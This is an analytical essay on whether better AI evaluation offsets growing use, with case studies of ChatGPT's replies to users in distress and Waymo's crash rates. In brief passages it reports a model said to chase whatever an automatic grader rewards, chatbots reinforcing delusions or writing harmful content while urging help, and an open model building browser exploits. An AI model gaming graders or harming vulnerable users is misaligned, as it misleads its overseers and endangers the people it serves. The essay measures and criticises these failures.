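# Does better AI evaluation reduce harm when AI use is growing faster?

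## Harm as failure rate times amount of use

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do and how often they go wrong. Developers test their models before release and often afterwards, and governments have begun to expect this. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both push developers of the most advanced models to assess large-scale risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rules leave the method largely open.

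AI use has grown at the same time. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by September or October 2026, according to company announcements compiled by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI still reported "more than 1.2 billion" on 2 December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

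A system that fails half as often but serves three times as many people produces more failures overall. So total harm can rise even as evaluation improves. Whether it does depends on how fast failure rates fall, how fast use grows, how bad each failure is, and whether anyone acts on what the tests find.

### The formula and its terms

Exposure, written N, is how much people use a system over a stated period, counted in a stated unit: users, queries, miles driven, or runs of an agent (an AI program that carries out a task in many steps on its own). The hazard rate, p, is the frequency of one defined failure per unit of exposure. Severity, h, is the average harm that one such failure does, in dollars, injuries or some other unit. Expected harm over the period is the product:

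H = N × p × h

The first two factors give the expected number of failures, and the third converts failures into harm. Analysts in other fields have long worked this way. Jackson and colleagues trace the practice to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. In computer security, the FAIR framework splits risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss.

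The scheme is harder to apply to AI than to reactors. Engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting can fail in ways nobody has listed. A hazard rate applies only to a failure that somebody has defined. A chatbot, for example, has one rate for inventing legal citations and another for giving wrong drug doses. Its total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from every kind of failure, including those for which no test exists.

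Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes growth easier to follow:

growth of H = growth of N + growth of p + growth of h

Growth here means the change in the natural logarithm. If use doubles (+0.69), the hazard rate falls by 40% (−0.51) and severity doesn't change, the total is +0.18, so harm rises by 20%.

The formula holds for averages, which can change together. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent of one another, an assumption Jackson and colleagues call rarely justified. ChatGPT is an example. Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI* that people first came for help with writing and code, and that over the past year they have moved into other subjects, including health and finance. A mistake about a medicine is likely to do more damage than a clumsy paragraph. As the amount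 of use (N) grows, the average harm per failure (h) can therefore grow too, even if the model makes mistakes at the same rate.

Nobody observes the number of failures directly, either. If d is the fraction of failures that someone notices and records, the number of recorded failures is d × N × p. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million in August 2024 to about 700 million in July 2025. If overall AI use grew at a similar pace, recorded incidents per user fell by more than half. That could mean that systems became safer (a lower p) or that a smaller share of their failures reached the database (a lower d), but we cannot tell which from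 the counts alone.

A second tracker shows how much d matters. The OECD's monitoring, which Help Net Security also cites, has recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The two projects cover the same world but use different rules for what counts as an incident.

### Break-even growth

Suppose the hazard rate falls by a fraction r while exposure grows by a factor g. Expected harm becomes gN × (1 − r)p × h. It equals the old figure when g(1 − r) = 1, which gives the break-even growth:

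g = 1 / (1 − r)

Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions about medicines each month, and one answer in 10,000 contains a wrong dose. That makes 1,000 wrong doses a month. Through an evaluation, the developers find the main cause and fix it, which cuts the rate by 80%, to one in 50,000, and the monthly total to 200. Break-even growth is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the total returns to 1,000 when use reaches 50 million questions a month. If use grows by 10% a month, that takes about 17 months.

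| Fall in the hazard rate | Break-even growth in use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Small reductions in the failure rate offset very little growth in use, but the last few percentage points offset a great deal. If the failure rate falls by 90%, use can grow to 10 times its original level before total harm exceeds its starting point, and a 99% fall raises that limit to 100 times. If each failure also becomes twice as harmful, these limits halve.

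ChatGPT's weekly users multiplied by 12 in a little under three years. If use is measured by weekly users and the severity of failures is constant, the rate of any given failure would have had to fall by eleven twelfths, or 92%, to keep its expected harm at the 2023 level. In the last of those years, weekly users rose from 800 million to 1.2 billion, a factor of 1.5, which a one-third fall in the failure rate would offset. Growth sped up again late in that year. Fry told Kantrowitz that the step from 1 billion to 1.2 billion took about 60 days. If that pace held for a year, use would roughly triple.

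This calculation depends on the unit used to measure AI use. In August 2024, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) compared two of OpenAI's figures. Weekly users of ChatGPT had doubled in nine months. Use of OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products, had doubled in about five weeks, after the release of a cheaper and better model. The API figure counted tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Someone estimating harm from software that runs on the API would have needed a far higher growth rate than someone counting ChatGPT users.

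The number of users is becoming an even worse measure of use. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which run all the time and act without a prompt. Mediasat reports that they browse websites for the user and, with permission, sign in to accounts. A person who turns one on still counts as one weekly user, but the number of actions taken for them that could go wrong may rise many times over.

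Growth past the break-even point means only that total harm has risen, not that the growth was a mistake. Each use is still safer than it was, and some of the new users may have given up a worse source of advice.

### Knowing the rate, lowering it, and building a stronger model

People use "progress in AI safety testing" loosely for several different developments, and only one of them lowers a hazard rate by definition.

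The first is a more accurate estimate of p, which doesn't by itself change how often the system fails. Suppose the chatbot's true rate of wrong doses is one in 10,000. A first test of 1,000 questions finds none, and a later test of a million questions finds 103. The later estimate is much more accurate, though it makes the chatbot look much worse. Patients don't benefit from it until someone acts on it.

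Lowering the failure rate, p, means changing the system or the way people use it, for example by repairing the model, filtering its answers, or requiring a pharmacist to check every dose. These changes can lower p without any measurement, but then nobody can say by how much.

A more capable model can do harder things, which often lowers some hazard rates. A model that improves from 90% to 95% correct on a set of questions has halved its error rate on questions of that kind. But many failures are not wrong answers. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely good at hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, and said it tended to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward. This is one reviewer's impression, and measuring a failure rate would require counting failures. But OpenAI's chief executive,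 Sam Altman, conceded at the release that the company had more work to do to make the new models "nice to work with".

Capability can also raise h, because criminals get the same increase in skill as researchers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It used published security fixes that had not yet reached users. Such attacks used to take considerable time and expertise. The same increase in skill can thus lead a model to make fewer mistakes for ordinary users and do more damage in the hands of the few who mean harm.

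Jackson and colleagues treat capabilities as sources of risk rather than as risks themselves, because whether a capability leads to harm depends on the particular people, targets and defences involved. Help Net Security notes that developers regularly publish results on reasoning and coding, but report safety tests less consistently and for fewer models, so outsiders know a good deal about how capable the leading models are and rather little about p.

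### Why users and index points do not compare

Testing the claim that deployment is growing faster than measured capability requires a measure of capability. A convenient one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from benchmarks, or standard tests. The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

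Epoch AI found in one analysis that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. According to a later analysis, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and Epoch AI notes that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared that month. The newest record is above that trend. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release on 9 November 2026, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had just changed its statistical method, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, cautions that the new scores depend on how the method handles perfect results.

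The score of OpenAI's best model rose by about a third, from about 126 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 169 for GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI's weekly users grew twelvefold. Use appears to have grown far more than capability.

The comparison is meaningless because the zero of the index is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If it had assigned them 5 and 25 instead, the gaps between models would be the same, but OpenAI's best score would have risen from about 1 to 44, and capability would appear to have grown 44-fold, well ahead of use. Epoch AI warns that a score on the index is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores.

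The claim still fails if the index is converted into something more concrete. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the testing organisation METR, which is the length of software task, in a human expert's working time, that a model completes half the time. If that relation held throughout, 43 points would be between eight and nine doublings, close to a 400-fold increase. Capability therefore grew by a third, 44-fold or 400-fold, depending on the measure, and we can't learn anything about harm by comparing any of these figures with a twelvefold growth in users.

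The index can be linked to harm only through the hazard rate, p. To offset a twelvefold growth in use, p would have had to halve about 3.6 times while the index rose by 43 points, or about once for every 12 points. Researchers could check whether it did by counting a defined failure in successive models under the same conditions. The result would surely differ between types of failure. The rate of arithmetic slips might well have halved that fast, but for help with cyberattacks, harm per use could have risen with the index.

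The models people use also differ from the highest-scoring models. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores about 159, while GPT-5.5 Instant, released twelve days later, scores about 144. That gap amounts to a year of progress at the frontier. The p in the formula should therefore be the average failure rate of the models that answer people's queries.

### What a clean test record can show

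Suppose each use fails independently with probability p. The chance that N uses in a row all go well is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the failure rate p is one in a million. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 tests is about 0.1%. In a billion uses, the expected number of failures is 1,000, and at least one is virtually certain. Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) put ChatGPT's traffic in August 2025 at more than 3 billion messages a day. At that volume, ChatGPT handles a billion messages in eight hours, and a failure with a rate of one in a million per message would happen about every 30 seconds.

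A tester who has seen no failures can still put a ceiling on p. The question is how high p could be before a spotless record became implausible, where implausible means a chance of under 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n tests and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If the true rate were above 3/n, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

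After 1,000 tests without a failure, the ceiling on p is 0.3%. Over a billion uses, that allows for up to 3 million failures, while the true number in this example is 1,000. The test is too small to distinguish a system that will fail 1,000 times from one that will fail 3 million times. Showing that p is no higher than one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure.

If n random tests produce no failures, the rule gives a ceiling of 3N/n on the expected number of failures over N uses. If N grows twelvefold and n stays the same, the ceiling also rises twelvefold. A developer who relies on counting failures in random tests must therefore increase the number of tests as fast as use grows just to keep the same ceiling on total failures.

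Real tests usually justify a weaker bound than the formula gives. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. The bound also holds only for uses that resemble the tests, and tests written by the developer's own staff may miss unusual questions that the public will ask.

Whether the expected number of failures matters, or the chance of at least one, depends on how severe a failure is. For wrong doses, the number matters, and nobody would expect it to be zero. If a failure could kill thousands of people at once, the concern is that it happens at all. Even at a rate of one in a billion, there is a 63% chance of at least one such failure in a billion uses.

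### How a result can change the total

An evaluation affects expected harm only through the decisions people make, and different decisions change different terms of the formula. Retraining the model or blocking the answers that go wrong lowers p. Limiting use lowers N, or keeps the system away from the people in whose hands h would be greatest. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers in November 2026. The model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. Not releasing a model sets N to zero for the public, though people may use another company's model instead.

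Limits and refusals work only while the developer controls access to the model. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, where the developer can cut off a user or withdraw the model. Anyone can download a model such as GLM 5.3, so a bad evaluation result that arrives after release comes too late for the developer to do either. A good result can also raise N by persuading cautious customers to start using the system.

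## ChatGPT and users in distress: a small rate among a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 1.2 million people were expressing suicidal intent each week and 560,000 were showing signs of psychosis or mania.

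OpenAI also said that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model and that the rate of bad replies in these conversations had fallen by at least 65%. The number of ChatGPT users has since grown by up to half.

### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a distressed conversation looks like and which replies are acceptable, and used them to estimate how often such conversations occur. Rare events are hard to count this way. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches all seven but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others will flag about 17 people, more than double the true number. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve and its users' behaviour changes.

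OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the 3 billion messages a day reported in August 2025, that is 1.5 million messages a day. The 0.15% figure for users covers only explicit indicators.

Both figures describe users, not failures of the model, so neither is a hazard rate. The expected number of people who receive a bad reply is N × q × p, where N is the number of users, q is the share of them in distress and p is the chance that ChatGPT answers such a person badly. OpenAI published q and how much p fell, but not p itself for ordinary traffic.

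### How clinicians and software graded the replies

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. They found that the new GPT-5 model gave 52% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer on psychosis, mania and similar symptoms.

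The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71–77% of the time. Random disagreement can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, they would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of bad replies then fell from 30% to 10%, the clinicians would report a fall from 36% to 22%, which is a 39% improvement instead of the real 67%. Disagreement over what good care looks like is harder to correct for, because there is no agreed true share to recover.

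OpenAI also had language models grade more than 1,000 hard conversations on each topic. The share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania. The second increase should be discounted somewhat because, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. A new model will look better on questions chosen because an earlier model failed them, even if it fails just as often as the earlier model on other questions. OpenAI says that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

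The table gives five measurements of the new model's improvement on suicide and self-harm. One is the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o, and the other four are comparisons with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The last two columns give each measurement's break-even growth and the number of bad replies that would remain if use grew 1.5-fold and nothing else changed.

| Measurement | Fall in bad replies | Break-even growth | Bad replies after 1.5-fold growth, as a share of the earlier number |
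|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, estimated by OpenAI | 65% | 2.9 times | 53% |
| More than 1,000 hard conversations, graded by software | 61% | 2.6 times | 59% |
| Hard cases, graded by clinicians | 52% | 2.1 times | 72% |
| System card test on self-harm intent | 47% | 1.9 times | 80% |
| System card test on self-harm instructions | 44% | 1.8 times | 85% |

### Fewer bad replies, more users

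If the share of weekly users who express suicidal intent stays at 0.15%, growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion users raises their number from 1.2 million a week to 1.8 million. A 65% fall in the rate of bad replies more than offsets this growth. If one in ten of these people received a bad reply before the update, the number receiving one would fall from 120,000 a week to 63,000, which is 3.5% of 1.8 million. If the original rate was one in a hundred, it would fall from 12,000 to 6,300. The total falls by nearly half in both cases, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how large it was before the update.

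The user count is also uncertain, because OpenAI's 1.2 billion is a collective figure that may include other products. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that more than one billion people use ChatGPT alone each week. With exactly one billion users, 1.5 million people a week would express suicidal intent, and there would be 44% as many bad replies as before. Even with the highest user count, growth would be far too small to cancel a 65% fall in the rate of bad replies.

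A change in q, the share of users expressing suicidal intent, could affect the result more. If use grew 1.5-fold and the rate of bad replies fell by 65%, the number of bad replies would return to its old level once q reached about 0.29%. The share could rise that far if new users were more troubled than early ones, or if people grew used to confiding in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten American adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health.

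Platformer asked in 2025 for new data within six months to a year. OpenAI gave no new prevalence figures in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) or *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). NPR in August 2026 and the review *AI in Psychotherapy* both multiplied the 2025 percentages by 900 million users, which assumes that those percentages had not changed.

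The May update did report safer replies. OpenAI had begun giving ChatGPT short notes on warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. On GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases that developed over several conversations rose by 39%. The break-even formula needs the fall in unsafe replies, which depends on the starting rate. If 60% of replies were safe before, a 39% rise would take them to 83% and cut failures by 58%. Starting from 70%, the same rise would cut failures by 91%. Since no score can pass 100%, the starting rate was at most 72%, so before the notes were added the model was failing at least 28% of these deliberately hard cases, seven months after the October retraining.

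### Independent tests

OpenAI wrote the guides, chose the cases and published the results, so outside tests are especially important. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published the largest in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight developers, then used software to score the replies for 14 behaviours that clinical experts helped define. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o and two other older models.

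The direction of the change agrees with OpenAI's account, but its size depends on which models are compared. A drop from 69% to 36% gives a break-even growth of 1.9, while a drop from 82% to 2% gives 41. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so these percentages aren't failure rates in ordinary use. Transluce also relied on the developers for information about how real users talk and for special access to their systems, though it published a template of the agreements it signed.

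Many of the remaining failures came when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note or a story about suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that models increasingly urge the user to seek support while supplying the harmful content they asked for in the same reply. A test that looked only for a hotline number would pass such a reply. Clinicians working with the company Mpathic also tested six models using 300 role-played conversations about suicide and found that the models handled explicit risk better than vague signs, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

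Longer conversations give a model more chances to go wrong. 404 Media describes a test in which researchers spent 116 turns keeping up the delusion that reality is a computer simulation. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models, and GPT-5.2 was much safer.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) is less favourable to OpenAI, finding that 12% of GPT-5's replies on self-harm and suicide were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. If ordinary conversations followed that pattern, the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 would have led to 2.4 times as many harmful replies even without growth in use. The paper compares these models with Ash, a specialised mental health chatbot that scored 0.4%, and appears to come from Ash's makers, so its figures need the same caution as OpenAI's. Still, they are a reason not to assume that each release is safer than the last.

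The version of ChatGPT also matters. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions in August 2025, before OpenAI's update, using 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones. Clinicians rated the answers without knowing which version had produced them. All three versions often responded inappropriately. In the free version, which most of the public uses, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic statements than for the neutral ones, according to Psychiatric News. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025) reports that British psychologists still got dangerous advice from the free version after the update.

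ChatGPT's user count leaves out people who reach the same models through other companies' products. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, asked five models 30 questions about suicide, each 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the API that outside developers use. On the six questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, the models gave direct answers 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% through the apps. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, with 1 direct answer in 600 through the API and 35 in 600 through the app. On the next most dangerous group of questions, however, it was more cautious in the app. Someone who tested ChatGPT through only one route would have overestimated or underestimated its caution on the other, depending on the question.

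When a user with suicidal thoughts asks for advice, a good answer is direct and says where to find help, so a direct answer isn't always a failure. Cantor and colleagues note that refusing to engage may itself do harm.

An average over all users can also hide a group at higher risk. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI had promised to notify parents about their teenagers' safety, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that the alerts did not reach them. Such a safeguard can reduce harm only if the software recognises the danger and an adult receives the message in time.

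### Distress, harm and help

OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% is not by itself evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because many of the 1.2 million people in distress each week would have been in distress without it. Platformer cites a finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Even if OpenAI's 0.15% were entirely different people every week, they would add up to 7.8% of users over a year. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in age and country, and many people never tell a chatbot what they are thinking.

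Some users may be better off after talking to ChatGPT. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that people who feel they are a burden to others are drawn to chatbots because chatbots are free, always available and nonjudgmental. She said that they can help some people who are struggling, but that their safeguards sometimes fail. If ChatGPT persuades people to seek help who would otherwise have told no one, growth in use could reduce net harm even if it increases the number of bad replies. The tests above can't settle this because they grade text and don't track what happens to users afterwards.

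At least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o had been filed against OpenAI by October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot caused them. Florida has also sued the company. In an amended complaint described by Platformer, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. If so, OpenAI's own decisions raised the failure rate. In February 2026, OpenAI said that a court had combined a number of the mental health cases into a single California proceeding, and asked the public to reserve judgement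 until the facts emerge.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths in which a chatbot played a part, because no one knows what share of those deaths is detected. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. Her therapist had not known that she was suicidal. Her parents did not learn that she had confided in ChatGPT until months later, when her best friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation.

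## Driverless taxis: counted miles, and the crashes they replace

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, knows exactly how far its cars drive, and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires it to report their crashes. Anyone can therefore work out how often the cars crash, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for ChatGPT's bad replies.

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to the company's Safety Impact page. That is nearly five times the total of 56.7 million at the end of January 2025, 17 months earlier. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total at the end of September 2025 as 127 million. Growth has slowed recently, with 50.7 million miles driven in the second quarter of 2026, barely more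 than the 49.9 million in the first.

### Crashes per million miles

The table compares Waymo's crash record up to June 2026 with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
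| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo publishes the rates and the reductions, and the counts follow from them by arithmetic. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, the method Waymo names. Such an interval is the range of true rates that could plausibly produce a given count of rare, independent events. They leave out uncertainty in the human rates, which makes little difference because those rates are based on billions of miles and nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller record.

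With only three serious crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to three times the estimate. Even the top of that range is far below the human rate. The count may also be incomplete, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only when it has a police report to confirm it, and some reports arrive after publication.

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses police crash records and official estimates of miles driven from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of human crashes by all human miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

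NHTSA estimates that the police never learn of about 32% of injury crashes, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. Waymo therefore also raises the human injury rate by nearly half (1/0.68 ≈ 1.47) to account for unreported crashes. The 32% is a national figure and may be wrong for San Francisco or Phoenix, but without the correction Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% below the human one. The other two rows have no such correction, so their human rates are probably too low.

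The comparison group is everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night.

Much of this research comes from Waymo, although two of its earlier comparisons passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human benchmarks, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted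 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

These results apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reported that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was below that of human ride-hail drivers, while its competitor Cruise's was well above the human rate. The samples were small, about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise.

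More miles have made the estimates more precise. At 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* found a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87–99%. At 271.3 million miles, the interval has narrowed to about 94–98%, but the reduction is still 96%, so there is no sign that the crash rate itself has changed.

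### More crashes at a lower rate

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo also gives an earlier count of 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, so there were 46 in the next 200.2 million.

| Miles driven | Airbag crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| First 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 |
| Next 200.2 million | 46 | 0.23 |

The crash rate fell by 52%. A fall this large is very unlikely to be chance, and easier streets don't explain it, because the human benchmark for airbag crashes hardly moved. The fall gives a break-even growth of 2.1, but the second block of miles is 2.8 times as large as the first, so it contains 35% more crashes. It also took less time to drive, so crashes per month rose by even more.

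Waymo's more recent improvement is smaller and less convincing. Its overall injury rate fell about 5% between March and June 2026, from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmark fell about 4% over the same period, from 3.91 to 3.77. Most of the improvement may therefore reflect a change in where the cars drove, or in the benchmark data, rather than better driving.

Crash counts alone would have made the cars seem to be getting worse. The same was true of early testing in California. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* reports that autonomous miles and crashes there both rose every year from 2015 to 2022 except 2020.

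### Replaced miles and additional miles

Waymo's 183 injury crashes are its realised harm in that category. The net harm is those crashes minus the ones that would have happened without Waymo, which depend on what its passengers would have done instead.

If a passenger would otherwise have taken a car with a human driver, each million miles avoids 3.77 injury crashes and causes 0.67, a saving of 3.10. If the passenger would have stayed at home or taken a bus that was running anyway, the robotaxi adds 0.67 crashes and avoids none. If s is the share of robotaxi miles that replace human-driven miles, the net change in injury crashes per million robotaxi miles is

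0.67 − 3.77s

This is zero when s is about 18%. Above that share, more robotaxi miles mean fewer injury crashes overall, even though Waymo's own crashes keep rising. The next table shows the formula's results for all 271.3 million miles.

| Share of miles that replace human driving | Net change in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 841 fewer |
| 50% | 329 fewer |
| 25% | 73 fewer |
| 10% | 81 more |
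| 0% | 183 more |

At the published crash rates, Waymo's service increases crashes only if it adds more than about 4.6 miles of driving for each mile it replaces. Waymo's conclusion that its service does not increase crashes is therefore plausible, but its argument is mistaken. It argues that crashes could rise only if the service increased total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. Yet if every Waymo mile were additional, there would be 183 more injury crashes, while total driving in those cities, which runs to billions of miles, would hardly change.

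Some additional miles are unavoidable because a robotaxi drives empty between passengers. If a five-mile ride requires three empty miles, only 63% of the robotaxi's miles can replace private car miles, which is still far above 18%. The share is higher when a robotaxi replaces a taxi with a human driver, because those taxis drive empty too.

The human rate in the formula should be the rate for the drivers Waymo replaces. Waymo compares its service to human ride-hailing, and professional drivers may crash less than average. If their injury rate were half the average, s would have to exceed 36%. People also crash much less in Phoenix than in San Francisco, so replacing a million human miles avoids a net 1.4 injury crashes in Phoenix, compared with six in San Francisco.

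A count of crashes also ignores differences in severity within a category. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model. If it is right, the car reduced the harm without reducing the number of crashes.

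### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their safety, depending on what one wants to prove.

The United States has roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

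Estimating the rate to within 20% takes much longer. The margin of error on a count of n rare events is about 1.96/√n, which falls to 0.2 when n reaches 96. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would reach 96 deaths after 9.6 billion miles. A fleet five times as safe would need 48 billion, because it would have one-fifth as many deaths per mile.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the lowest of these figures. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 2.7 deaths, with a 7% chance of none. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would therefore just miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. The distance is more than enough to compare serious-injury crashes, because human drivers would have had 58 of them.

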